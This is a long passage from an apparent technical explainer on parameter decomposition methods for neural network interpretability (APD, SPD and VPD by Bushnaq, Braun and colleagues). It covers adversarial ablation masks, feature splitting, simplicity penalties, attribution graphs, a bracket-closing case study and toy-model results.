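Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly binary importances with a continuous cut-off scale. For each subcomponent on each input, the predictor would estimate how strongly one has to favor brevity before leaving that subcomponent out. If each subcomponent in the example is considered separately, the cut-offs would be about 10.7 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.0017 for a C that contributes 0.05. These cut-offs depend on the contributions, not on one chosen weight. A reader could start with A alone and add the others for more accuracy. The current importances allow this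 to some extent, but VPD does not train them for it. The proposal would show the trade-off between brevity and accuracy but not remove it, since a short explanation would still lose some of the behavior.

Even a full curve of loss against L0 could make a decomposition look better than it is. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they could easily make the selected subcomponents reproduce the output almost perfectly by training directly on the run that uses only those subcomponents, as APD does. They left this objective out of VPD's training loss because a good score obtained this way would not show that the decomposition had captured more of the target model's computation.

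## Why unneeded components must be removable in any combination

A few selected components can reproduce a network's output even if the omitted ones affect it, as long as the omitted ones cancel out. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that, on any input, every set of components that includes the causally important ones be enough to compute the target model's output. They call a decomposition that meets this requirement mechanistically faithful. The unneeded components can then be present, absent or partly present without changing the output. Goodfire's summary says that on inputs that don't need a subcomponent, one can remove it "(or not!)" without hurting performance.

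The weight-sum constraint, or parameter faithfulness, concerns only one of these sets, the one that contains everything.

### One set of weights or many

Ablation masks make the difference precise. If each subcomponent of a weight matrix W has a mask m, the partly ablated matrix is

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + mₙuₙvₙᵀ + m_Δ Δ

Each mask is again m = g + (1 − g)r, where g is the causal importance. For Δ, g is always 0. (SPD has no Δ, so it leaves out the last term of W′.) Mechanistic faithfulness requires the network with weights W′ to approximately match the target model's output for every choice of r values between 0 and 1.

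If every r is 1, W′ equals W, and the weight-sum constraint covers only this case. If every r is 0, the masks equal the importances, and the network contains only what the explanation keeps. With two unneeded subcomponents, the permitted masks form a square with these two cases at opposite corners. APD's output loss runs only the selected components, so it covers the corner where both are off. Neither the constraint nor the loss covers the rest of the square, including the corners where only one subcomponent is off.

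With more subcomponents, the unchecked region becomes enormous. In VPD's language model, the number of ways to switch the unneeded subcomponents fully on or off at a typical token position has more than 11,000 digits, and that count excludes partial ablations.

If nothing nonlinear follows the components, their contributions to the output add up. Getting the correct output both with all the unneeded components present and with all of them removed then shows only that their contributions total zero, whereas mechanistic faithfulness requires each contribution to be zero. In a nonlinear network, removing components one at a time isn't enough either. Suppose an output is the smaller of 1 and a + b, and two components supply a = 1 and b = 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0, so at least one must count as important. The requirement is met even if only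 one does, so the explanation can still omit the other, which serves as a backup.

### Random and adversarial masks

Training can't run the network with every permitted combination of masks, so it samples them. SPD draws its masks uniformly at random, and one draw per training step was enough in practice. Masking every subcomponent at once is noisy, so SPD also uses a loss that masks one weight matrix at a time and leaves the others at full strength. VPD merges the two losses. At each token position, it picks a random number of the 24 decomposed matrices to mask and keeps the original weights for the rest. It then uses KL divergence to measure how much the masked network's output distribution differs from the original network's.

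In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that enough random draws would approximately cover all the combinations. But the draws control the average error, which can be small even if a few combinations cause very large errors. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions without an adversary, they could find permitted masks whose output matched the target model's less closely than random output did. They acknowledge having underestimated how much the worst case matters.

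VPD therefore adds masks chosen by gradient ascent. It runs the masked network, calculates how the error would change with each r, and moves each r in the direction that increases the error. If a value leaves the range from 0 to 1, VPD resets it to the nearest end. The process repeats, and training then adjusts the subcomponents and their predicted importances to reduce the error the search found. The search also covers Δ.

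Starting a new search for every batch of text would take a lot of compute. During training, VPD instead keeps the r values from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. The search could then get stuck at a local maximum, which would make the adversarial loss look better than it should. For evaluation, the researchers start a new search on each batch and give it more steps. They also keep the random masks in training, with the same weight as the adversarial ones, mainly to prevent training from stalling early on.

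Bushnaq and colleagues compared two training runs that differed only in the adversarial loss. The adversarial run had a much better cross-entropy loss when the r values were small, meaning most of the unneeded weights were gone. In their LessWrong post about VPD, they write that the adversary also seemed important for finding the subcomponents that belong in circuit diagrams. They think this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which use random ablations or look for the largest set of parts they can remove at once. Their evidence comes from one small model, so it is a stronger reason to retest those methods than to conclude that they are flawed.

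### Two components that cancel

A test that removes two components together can miss effects that appear when only one is removed. Suppose that on some input P contributes +3 to an output and Q contributes −3, with nothing nonlinear afterwards. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only Q raises it by 3 and removing only P lowers it by 3.

Suppose two components contribute 3 and −3 to the output. A test that removes all the unneeded components together would accept an importance of 0 for both, because their contributions cancel. If the components are instead scaled by independent random masks p and q, each uniform between 0 and 1, the error is 3(p − q). Each mask has a variance of 1/12, so the mean squared error is 9 × (1/12 + 1/12) = 1.5. An adversary that sets one mask to 1 and the other to 0 raises the squared error to 9.

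The gap affects how strong the minimality penalty can be before the pair disappears from the explanation. If P and Q both have importance g, the mean squared error is 1.5(1 − g)² with random masks and 9(1 − g)² with adversarial ones. With a penalty of β per unit of importance, the best g falls to 0 at β = 1.5 with random masks and at β = 9 with adversarial ones, so the penalty must be six times as strong to remove the pair when the masks are adversarial.

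Bushnaq and colleagues count both members of such a pair as causally important, which is sensible if anyone plans to use the decomposition. Someone who deleted Q to change the model's behavior on other inputs would also shift the output on this input by 3, and would not know to expect that from an explanation that listed neither component.

But the test result depends on how the components are grouped. If P and Q belong to the same component, their contributions cancel inside it, and removing it fully or partially has no effect. VPD tests the rank-one subcomponents separately and groups them only after training. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test stricter than necessary, because two subcomponents have two masks to vary while the grouped component has one. They don't know whether this causes serious problems in practice.

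### Lookup tables and combined explanations

The lookup table with an invented component for each datapoint cannot pass this test. On any one datapoint, the components for all the others count as unneeded, so the test may switch them on. Their weights suit other datapoints, and nothing prevents them from changing the output on this one.

The same problem appears on a small scale when the 2×2 identity matrix is split into four components, each for a different input direction, and a correction of minus the identity. On the input (1, 0), the component for that direction gives the right output. Adding the components for (1, 1) and (1, −1), which output (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), doubles the total to (2, 0). Adding only the correction instead reduces it to (0, 0). An adversary can therefore cause a squared error of 1, while random masks give an average squared error of 1/6.

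A decomposition with only the components for (1, 0) and (0, 1) passes the test, because neither contributes anything along the other's direction. If the four input directions are equally common, this version needs an average of 1.5 components per input instead of 1. The requirement makes explanations slightly longer, but the components also handle new inputs such as (2, 1).

A decomposition can still contain narrow components if they don't overlap. In a single linear layer, a component that responds to one input and contributes nothing on any other must read from a direction perpendicular to all the other inputs. If the layer takes in 768 activations, at most 768 inputs can have such a component, since those inputs would have to be linearly independent. One evaluation batch for the language model has far more token positions than that. Nonlinear functions in later layers could suppress some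 of the overlap and allow more of these components, but a full lookup table would require them to suppress a great deal.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose input x₁ needs the components in set S₁, and x₂ needs those in S₂. By definition, a network with both sets should still give approximately the right output on each input, because it contains everything that input needs and the test allows the extra components to be present.

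If unneeded components can't be removed in any combination, combining two correct explanations can produce an incorrect one. Suppose that on input x₁, component A outputs 5, P adds 3 and Q subtracts 3, and that input x₂ needs P. We can explain x₁ with A and x₂ with P, and each explanation works alone. But a network with only A and P outputs 8 on x₁ instead of 5, because Q is no longer there to cancel P.

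Bushnaq and colleagues see this as one of the main attractions of the approach. In principle, researchers could explain individual predictions, merge them into accounts of narrow behaviors such as closing brackets, and continue toward the whole model. At the end, the combined set would contain nearly every subcomponent the model uses, and the weight-sum constraint would ensure that it behaved like the target model. The constraint doesn't help with the stages in between, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for those stages.

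### What prevents feature splitting

The SPD paper credited the weight-sum constraint with preventing feature splitting, but the VPD paper credits removability in any combination. It describes a hypothetical mechanism that needs two subcomponents but is split into many, each aligned with a different training input and only one important at a time. Random or adversarial masks switch on several of the others, which makes the output too large and changes its direction to a wrong one.

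The VPD paper has the better argument, because the ablation test excludes the five-component split of the identity matrix, which the sum constraint allows. If we drop the correction, the components no longer sum to the identity matrix, but the test still excludes the split because the components for (1, 1) and (1, −1) still double the output on (1, 0). The exclusion therefore doesn't depend on the sum constraint, although only that constraint ties the components to the target model's own weights.

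A bug in SPD also supports this view. In one toy model, too strong a minimality penalty caused SPD to split an output matrix of rank 50 into roughly one subcomponent for each of 100 features. The researchers later traced this to the function that clips the importances. To keep gradients flowing, the function multiplied values below 0 by 0.01 instead of setting them to 0, so masks could become slightly negative. The splitting largely disappeared once they ruled out negative masks. SPD's existing penalty on the sum had not prevented it. Bushnaq and colleagues note, however, that a stronger penalty caused this splitting, whereas feature splitting in the usual sense comes from a larger dictionary.

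Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD on the language model with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the number of subcomponents in the main decomposition, or from about 19,000 to 156,000. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were alive, meaning that they activated at least once per million tokens. The average number of active subcomponents and the accuracy of the output also stayed about the same. For comparison, they trained transcoders with dictionaries of 4,000 and 32,000 features, and the number of live features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

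This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split features just because it has room to. Even the smallest run had nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used, and adding more made no difference. The test doesn't show which requirement prevents splitting, since every run had both the Δ-component and the ablation tests. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, which suggests that random masks are enough to prevent splitting and that the adversary serves other purposes.

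They also looked for splitting by counting how many features in a small decomposition had more than one match in a large one, defining a match as a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions. The figure was 57.0 percent for transcoders that each replace a single layer, and 2.7 percent for VPD, comparing the smallest run with the largest. The difference is less impressive than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents match less well across runs in general. Between runs that differed only in their random seed, the best match for a subcomponent's write direction had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. The count of live subcomponents is the stronger result, because a method that produces few matches will also produce few double matches.

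### How much robustness to demand

Requiring strict robustness to every combination of removals can rule out decompositions that seem correct. In Bushnaq and colleagues' theoretical example, a network in superposition has more circuits than neurons and uses only a few circuits on each input. Interference from the inactive circuits is harmless as long as its positive and negative parts mostly cancel, but an adversary can remove the negative parts and keep the positive ones.

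Suppose 1,000 components are unneeded on an input, and half contribute +0.01 to an output while the other half contribute −0.01, so their total contribution is zero. An adversary who removes the 500 negative ones shifts the output by 5. Random masks produce a shift with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √(1,000/12), or about 0.09, so even a shift of 1 would be about 11 standard deviations from the mean. The adversary's shift grows in proportion to the number of components, but the random shift grows only with the square root of that number.

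One response is to prevent the adversary from tuning its masks to a single input. Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find systematic defects, where the same masks damage the output on many inputs. So when they evaluate a decomposition, they give each subcomponent the same r value throughout a batch. In training, each position in each slot of the batch has its own r values, but these carry over from one text to the next, which makes it harder for the adversary to exploit the noise in any one text.

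The table compares the effect in three cases, including a version of the cancelling pair in which 300 components of +0.01 and 300 of −0.01 replace P and Q. The typical errors are root mean squares.

| Unneeded components | Typical error, random masks | Error, masks tuned to one input | Typical error, same masks on another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, +3 and −3 on every input | 1.2 | 3 | 3 |
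| 600 components, ±0.01, same signs on every input | 0.07 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 components, ±0.01, signs vary by input | 0.09 | 5 | 0.16 |

Random masks reveal little error from the 600 components, although removing the wrong half would damage every output. This may be partly why random masks worked on toy models but not on a language model, where a cancellation can involve thousands of subcomponents. Adversarial masks tuned to one input expose the problem, but they penalize harmless interference even more. Only the shared masks distinguish harmful cancellation from harmless interference.

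Sharing masks doesn't determine how much robustness is enough, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer. They suggest considering which ablations somebody would actually perform, and on which inputs. For example, an editor who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology. Those subcomponents are very unlikely to match the pattern of interference on some unrelated text. If they did, the model would misbehave on that text and continue to work elsewhere.

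This standard is reasonable for deliberate edits and for combining explanations. Merging explanations switches on components that other inputs need, and these are not selected for the sign of their interference on the current input. Similar inputs might still interfere in a consistent way. Bushnaq and colleagues propose focusing future adversaries on sums of the subcomponents that other inputs in the batch need, which would test merged explanations directly. The standard is less reassuring for changes made by an optimizer, because fine-tuning also follows gradients and might find combinations that no editor would choose.

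The interfering circuits play a small part in computing the output, so Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a description without them is mostly, but not completely, mechanistically faithful. They consider this a good trade because the description becomes much shorter and fails only under very particular ablations on very particular inputs. Their own decomposition is far from completely robust. It withstands a short adversarial search but not a long one.

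How robust the output must be to removing components therefore determines whether the interference ends up in the explanation or in the unexplained residue. If removing any combination of unneeded components may shift the output by at most 0.5, at least 900 of the 1,000 components must count as needed. This leaves little residue in the behavior, but the explanation must then cover what 900 tiny contributions do together. If all 1,000 count as unneeded, the explanation stays short and gives the right output when they are all present or all absent, but removing only some of them can shift the output by up to 5. The components sum to the same weights in both cases, so the weight-sum constraint doesn't favor either one.

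## Simplicity: how much each component computes, and what stays unexplained

Only the simplicity requirement rules out a decomposition whose single component is the entire network. Such a decomposition would meet the weight-sum constraint exactly and pass every ablation test, because it leaves nothing to remove.

Simplicity also affects where the unexplained computation ends up. Most of it stays inside the components when they are large, whereas small components are each easy to describe but leave much of the computation in their interactions.

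### The rank penalty in APD

APD measures machinery by rank. On an input x, the penalty Braun and colleagues would ideally minimize is

Σ s_c(x) · rank(P_{c,l})

where the sum runs over components c and layers l, and s_c(x) is 1 if APD selects the component for x and 0 otherwise. A component costs more if it spans more layers or has a higher rank in any of them. The whole network, as a single component, would pay for the full rank of every matrix on every input.

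Rank is a whole number, so gradient descent can't lower it gradually. APD therefore uses a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. APD raises each singular value to a power p between 0 and 1 and adds up the results, a measure known as a Schatten norm.

For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01 has rank two. With p = 0.5, its penalty is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. Reducing the smaller value to zero lowers the penalty by 0.1, but subtracting 0.01 from the larger one lowers it by only 0.005. The penalty therefore mainly encourages the removal of small singular values, which lowers the rank.

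The conflict with the weight-sum constraint arises because this penalty also rewards shrinking a matrix that is already simple. Multiplying a rank-one matrix by 0.9 leaves its rank at one but cuts the penalty by 5 percent. Suppose a component should have a singular value of 1, and training minimizes the squared shortfall plus 0.4 times the penalty:

(1 − s)² + 0.4√s

The best value of s is about 0.89, so roughly a tenth of the mechanism is missing from the component.

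If another component supplies the missing tenth and APD selects both components for the same input, the penalty is about √0.9 + √0.1 = 1.26, compared with 1 for an undivided component. But components that APD doesn't select for an input add nothing to the penalty on that input, so the missing weights could sit in an unselected component, where they would complete the sum without appearing in the explanation.

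The output loss opposes this, because the selected components have to reproduce the target model's output by themselves. Braun and colleagues still observed shrinkage, and speculated that it came from a forced trade-off between the output loss and the simplicity penalty. They suspected that interference in the toy model of superposition also led each component to learn small amounts of other mechanisms. They tentatively attributed much of the shrinkage in the model that computes x + ReLU(x) to batch top-k selecting too many components.

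### Fixed rank in SPD

SPD doesn't need a singular-value penalty because its subcomponents have rank one by construction. Shrinking a subcomponent by a tenth would increase the errors in the sum and in the output without lowering the minimality penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues found almost no shrinkage in the toy models of superposition they decomposed with SPD. But SPD also dropped APD's top-k selection and gradient attributions, so this result doesn't show how much of APD's shrinkage came from the singular-value penalty.

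Rank-one pieces also take much less memory. In the language model that VPD decomposed, the matrix that feeds each layer's neurons has 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million. A rank-one piece of it needs 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. An APD component would have to store the full matrix for every layer, along with all the network's other matrices.

The drawback is that SPD has to split any mechanism that has a rank above one or spans several matrices. For instance, an output matrix that acts as one rank-50 mechanism becomes 50 subcomponents that someone has to put back together.

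### Rank-one matrices that do several jobs

A rank-one subcomponent can do more than one thing. For example, the matrix with rows (3, −3) and (−3, 3) has rank one. Suppose a ReLU follows each output. The input (1, 0) gives (3, −3), which the ReLUs turn into (3, 0), and the input (0, 1) ends up as (0, 3). If these inputs never occur together, the matrix contains two separate circuits, one for each output. It is also the sum of two rank-one matrices that hold one circuit each. The first has rows (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the second has rows (0, −3) and (0, 3).

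Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their VPD decompositions. Certain subcomponents seemed to take part in several unrelated computations, usually two, depending on whether the activations pointed strongly along or against the subcomponent's read direction.

They also describe a more extreme theoretical case, a construction by Alex Gibson called ping-pong superposition. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share exactly the same origin neurons or the same target neurons. If eight circuits write to the same direction u but read from different directions v₁ to v₈, their sum is

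uv₁ᵀ + … + uv₈ᵀ = u(v₁ + … + v₈)ᵀ

The sum of eight rank-one circuits that share a write direction is also an outer product of two vectors, so the eight circuits merge into one rank-one matrix. The same happens if they share a read direction and write to different places. A decomposition could therefore have eight subcomponents where the network has 64 circuits.

The merged and separate versions meet the other requirements equally well. They have the same sum, and each needs only one subcomponent from the group at a time, so the minimality penalty is equal. The merged subcomponent also passes the ablation test, because it counts as important whenever any of its circuits is in use. But someone who reads its label would find eight unrelated uses.

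### The frequency penalty in VPD

VPD adds a penalty that rises faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. For a batch of B texts with T tokens each, it is

(1/BT) Σ |g|^p · log₂(1 + Σ′ |g|^p)

The outer sum runs over every subcomponent at every token position. Σ′ sums that subcomponent's importances over the whole batch. If all importances are 0 or 1, a subcomponent that is important at s positions contributes s · log₂(1 + s) / (BT).

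Suppose eight circuits are each active on 10 tokens and never together. Before division by BT, the penalties are:

| | One merged subcomponent | Eight separate subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per subcomponent | 80 | 10 |
| Minimality penalty | 80 | 80 |
| Frequency penalty | 80 × log₂ 81 ≈ 507 | 8 × 10 × log₂ 11 ≈ 277 |
| Minimality plus half of frequency | 334 | 218 |

The last row uses the same ratio of penalty coefficients as the main VPD run, where the frequency penalty's coefficient was half the minimality penalty's. At that ratio, separating the circuits reduces the total by about a third.

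Bushnaq and colleagues partly justify the logarithm with an argument about precision. Rounding a subcomponent's weights causes a small error on every token that uses it. If this error grows with the square of the rounding, quadrupling the number of tokens quadruples the total error, and one more bit of precision per weight cancels the increase. The number of bits needed to describe the weights therefore grows with the logarithm of how often the network uses them. They chose the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best option.

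The penalty can also encourage too much splitting. With the weights above, dividing a subcomponent that is important on 80 tokens into two equally used pieces lowers the penalty even if both pieces are important on 8 of those tokens. The two penalties don't stop a general mechanism from being split into ever narrower pieces when those pieces are rarely important on the same tokens, so the ablation tests have to prevent it.

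Bushnaq and colleagues found that setting the penalty's coefficient too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents, which have too many unrelated uses. The penalty doesn't seem to remove the problem completely. In their explanation of why the model predicts "her" after "the princess lost", one subcomponent on the path from "princess" responds to female names and texts about women, but also to other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

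### Grouping subcomponents after training

Mechanisms that need several rank-one pieces pose the opposite problem. SPD left their grouping implicit, because the researchers already knew the mechanisms of the toy models. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for the grouping with the lowest description cost,

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of components, rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in component i, and sᵢ is the number of token positions at which at least one of them is important. Picking one component from a list of k takes log₂ k bits. The second term charges for the size of the component that a reader then has to study, and α sets the price.

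The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It chooses each merge partly at random, so that it doesn't get stuck with an early choice, but strongly favors the merges that lower the objective most. It continues until everything is in one group, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

The choice of α matters a great deal. If α is 0, the cheapest grouping is a single component containing everything, since log₂ 1 = 0. This is the whole-network decomposition again. For two subcomponents that are important equally often, a merge lowers the cost if

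α < c / (1 − c) × log₂(k) / 2

where c is the share of one subcomponent's uses that coincide with the other's. With 10,000 components, α = 1 would merge a pair that coincides on just over 13 percent of its uses, but α = 10 would require about 60 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues did not search carefully for a good value, so the components they report may not be the best grouping.

The algorithm is also limited because it counts only subcomponents that are important at the same token position. Attention uses query and key matrices to determine which earlier positions a token draws on, and value and output matrices to determine what information moves. A query subcomponent at one token and a key subcomponent at another may form a single mechanism without ever being important at the same position, so the algorithm would miss the connection.

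Some of the groups still seem plausible. One component in the language model combines subcomponents from the value matrices of two attention layers, and these subcomponents all seem important mainly on opening angle brackets. But Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, because they found most subcomponents interpretable individually. Grouping never changes the sum of the weights, so the weight-sum constraint can't help choose between 10,000 small components and a few hundred larger ones.

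### Short descriptions of weights and of computations

Rank, frequency and group size all describe the weights the network uses on an input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of those weights is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of what the network does with them. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they expect rank may fail in ways they haven't yet identified.

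A small network shows how far apart the two descriptions can be. Suppose one number t feeds three ReLU neurons, which subtract 0, 1 and 2 from it, and the output adds their values with weights 1, −2 and 2:

ReLU(t) − 2 ReLU(t − 1) + 2 ReLU(t − 2)

As t goes from 0 to 3, the output rises to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again. The matrices into and out of the neurons each have rank one. With 3,072 neurons, two such matrices could produce a curve with up to 3,072 bends.

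Here the offsets are constants, but in a large network, other subcomponents that write to the same neurons can shift those neurons' inputs in a similar way, making one subcomponent's contribution depend on which others are active. A decomposition with no leftover weights and no loss of behavior could list the right subcomponents for every input and still leave this dependence unexplained.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

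The diagrams with which Bushnaq and colleagues explain individual predictions are attribution graphs, with subcomponents as nodes. Let a be a subcomponent's activation, the amount of its read direction present in the incoming activations. The attribution from an earlier subcomponent e to a later one f is

(∂a_f/∂a_e)* · a_e · g_e

The derivative measures how much the later activation would change if the earlier one changed slightly. The asterisk means the calculation blocks gradients through all other subcomponents, which leaves only the direct effect. Multiplying the derivative by the earlier activation and its causal importance gives the strength of the edge.

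An edge's strength doesn't determine how the inputs combine. Suppose two activations, a and b, both equal 1. One network computes ab and another computes ReLU(a + b − 1). Both networks output 1, and the derivative of each output with respect to either input is also 1, so every edge has a strength of 1 and the two graphs are identical. But if a is 3 and b is 0, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 2.

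A computational graph would include the functions, so that one could use it to calculate the output from the input, whereas an attribution graph records influence at only one point. Even at that point, the numbers can be misleading because they rely on gradients, as APD's attributions did.

The missing functions are easier to supply for some connections than for others. The matrices that feed the neurons, and the query, key and value matrices, read linear combinations of earlier subcomponents' outputs, apart from normalization. Bushnaq and colleagues expect these to be fairly easy to understand. Matrices that read from neurons or attention heads are harder, because a nonlinear function comes between them and the earlier subcomponents. Each subcomponent that reads from a layer's neurons combines up to 3,072 values, each of which can depend on every subcomponent that feeds the layer.

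### How strongly subcomponents interact

There is some reason to expect simpler interactions than this worst case. If a network looks up the Eiffel Tower's city and adds months of the year in the same layer, nonlinear interaction between the two circuits would risk wrong answers, so Bushnaq and colleagues argue that training discourages it. They also suspect that VPD itself favors weak interactions, because it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if they all affect one another.

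The second argument applies only to some interactions. Suppose A adds 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron and C adds −3. Together they switch the neuron off, but without C the neuron outputs 2. If the network's output depends on that neuron, C can't count as unneeded. The ablation test therefore limits interactions between needed and unneeded subcomponents, but not those among the needed ones, which an explanation has to describe.

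Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary measurement of how strongly subcomponents interact in the matrices that feed the neurons. For each pair, they multiplied how much both write to the same neurons by how much both are important and have large activations at the same token positions. They scaled the result so that each subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1.

For example, suppose one subcomponent writes (1, 1, 0) to three neurons and another writes (0, 1, 1). The overlap of their weights is 1/2. If the first is important on 100 tokens, the second is important on 10 of those, and their activations are always equally strong, the overlap of their activations is 1/10. Their interaction relative to the first subcomponent is then 0.05, which suggests one could mostly ignore the second when studying the first.

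In the first layer of the language model, most values were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones occurred within a single component or involved a small set of subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. This is encouraging because a few widespread influences and many small groups would be much easier to study than a layer in which everything interacts. However, the clustering algorithm had grouped subcomponents that are important together, and the measurement also gives higher values to such subcomponents. The strong interactions within components therefore partly result from how the researchers formed the components.

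The second layer had especially many interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a possible sign that VPD decomposed it badly. They also describe the interaction measure as crude. It estimates how much two subcomponents overlap at the same neurons, but not whether the overlap changes the model's output or what function the neurons compute.

### Closing a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues studied how a model closes brackets. On the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. To explain this one prediction, they kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for a new, smaller set of causal importances that preserved it.

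When the search tested only the selected subcomponents, it found a graph with 14 nodes. In this graph, attention in the third layer carries information about "<" to the later token. That information then passes to the neurons of the third and fourth layers, where two subcomponents push most strongly toward ">".

Both subcomponents matter for predicting ">". Removing the fourth-layer one from the full model reduces the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the third-layer one reduces it to 0.243, and removing both reduces it to 0.046. With both removed, the model shifts toward other delimiters, such as ")", so it still seems to represent that something is open, but no longer which bracket to close.

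The two subcomponents' effects on this prompt are almost additive, even though the graph shows the third-layer subcomponent also feeding the fourth layer's neurons. Removing them separately lowers the prediction's log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.19 before rounding. Removing both lowers the log-odds by 3.22. The attributions alone could not have established this near-additivity, and it may not hold for other texts.

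The 14-node graph predicts ">" correctly when only its own subcomponents are on, but fails completely under adversarial ablation. When the researchers included adversarial masks in the search, the graph grew to 158 nodes. Besides the main path, the larger graph contains many subcomponents for other kinds of brackets, markup and mathematical text. Fourteen of them write the output of the third layer's attention at the last token alone.

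Attention in the second layer shows why the short graph is misleading. Removing that layer's relevant output subcomponents from the full model at the last token lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015. But removing them from the 158-node graph leaves the probability at almost 1 if the remaining importances serve as masks, and it falls to 0.021 only with adversarial masks. The second layer appears to carry information that helps the third layer search for an opening bracket, so the two layers work partly in sequence.

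The larger graph is a better list of what takes part in the computation, but it still leaves out much of the computation itself. Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't work out what one of its second-layer subcomponents responds to. The model's most likely next token directly after "u" is ">", with a probability of 0.119, but the model doesn't predict ">" after the comma. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model recognizes the comma as a sign that the expression is unfinished. This is plausible, but the graph doesn't contain a rule from which anyone could derive it.

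## Results on toy models with known mechanisms

Toy models are small enough that researchers can check a decomposition against the right answer. They can't do this for a language model, because nobody knows for certain how it performs tasks such as closing a bracket. Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks whose mechanisms they believed they could work out beforehand. Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed the same networks with SPD and added some harder versions. Both methods trained their components to sum to the target model's weights, so this requirement can't explain any difference between their results.

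### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest network is a standard toy model of superposition. It compresses a list of features, x, into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The model compresses features with a matrix W and recovers them with its transpose, Wᵀ. One version compresses 5 features into 2 dimensions, and another compresses 40 into 10. In the SPD experiments, each feature is zero 95 percent of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

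If only the third feature is active, Wx is the third column of W multiplied by that feature's value. The other columns cause a little interference in the output, but the ReLU removes most of it. Braun and colleagues therefore expected one mechanism per feature, a matrix with that feature's column of W and zeros everywhere else. These matrices have rank one and sum to W.

Two scores measure how well a decomposition matches these expectations. For each column of W, the researchers compare the same column in every component and pick the one closest in direction. The first score is the cosine similarity between the two columns, averaged over all features. The second is the length of the component's column divided by the length of the original. For example, if a column of W is (3, 4) and the best match is (2.7, 3.6), the cosine similarity is 1 and the length ratio is 0.9.

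| Model | APD cosine similarity | APD length ratio | SPD cosine similarity | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD found the right directions, but its columns were about 11 percent too short in the small model and 6.5 percent too short in the large one. Braun and colleagues observed that the components still summed to W, so the missing part of each column must have been in other components. The decomposition therefore met the constraint even though every mechanism was incomplete.

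SPD, which does not penalize the size of the weights, came within 1 percent of the right length. It also gave the same result with different random seeds and needed less tuning. APD was brittle on the small model. Braun and colleagues got it to work only by computing attributions from APD's own components instead of the target model, a change that didn't help on other networks. They blame strong interference between five features that share two dimensions.

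The scores don't measure what else a component contains, so the entire matrix W, taken as one component, would get a perfect 1 on both. SPD can't score well this way because each subcomponent is rank-one, and its single write direction can't match two columns unless they are parallel. An APD component can have a higher rank, so its scores are convincing only together with the plots of individual components, which show one main column in each.

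### A hidden identity matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues made the model harder by inserting an identity matrix I between the two steps:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

The identity matrix I leaves its input unchanged, but all the features pass through it, so a method prone to feature splitting might split this one mechanism into a separate piece for each feature. The researchers expected one subcomponent per feature in W and as many in I as it has dimensions, for a total of 5 + 2 = 7 in the small model and 40 + 10 = 50 in the large one.

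SPD found exactly these numbers of subcomponents with non-negligible weights. They still matched the columns of W well, with length ratios of 0.992 and 1.031. In the large model, the subcomponents were about 3 percent too long, so either other subcomponents subtracted the excess or the sum differed slightly from the network's weights.

The weight-sum constraint alone would not have led to this decomposition. In the small model, the columns of W form a regular pentagon. Let w₁ to w₅ be unit vectors in those five directions. The matrices w₁w₁ᵀ to w₅w₅ᵀ sum to 2.5 times the identity, so adding two rank-one pieces that sum to −1.5 times the identity would bring the total to I. With this split, an input with one active feature needs only one subcomponent of I, whereas SPD's decomposition uses two. SPD presumably did not produce this split because random masks would often switch on the other pieces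 and spoil the output.

APD failed to find the mechanisms in either size of this model. Bushnaq and colleagues call these networks "unmanageably difficult to correctly decompose" with APD, but they do not describe what it found instead.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues designed another network to see whether APD could separate computations that share neurons. Its input has 100 features, each nonzero 1 percent of the time, with values between −1 and 1. For each feature x, the network should output x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix gives each feature its own direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from this space and adds its results back to it. The transpose of the random matrix then recovers the 100 outputs. A residual connection carries the original x past the neurons, so they only have to compute ReLU(x).

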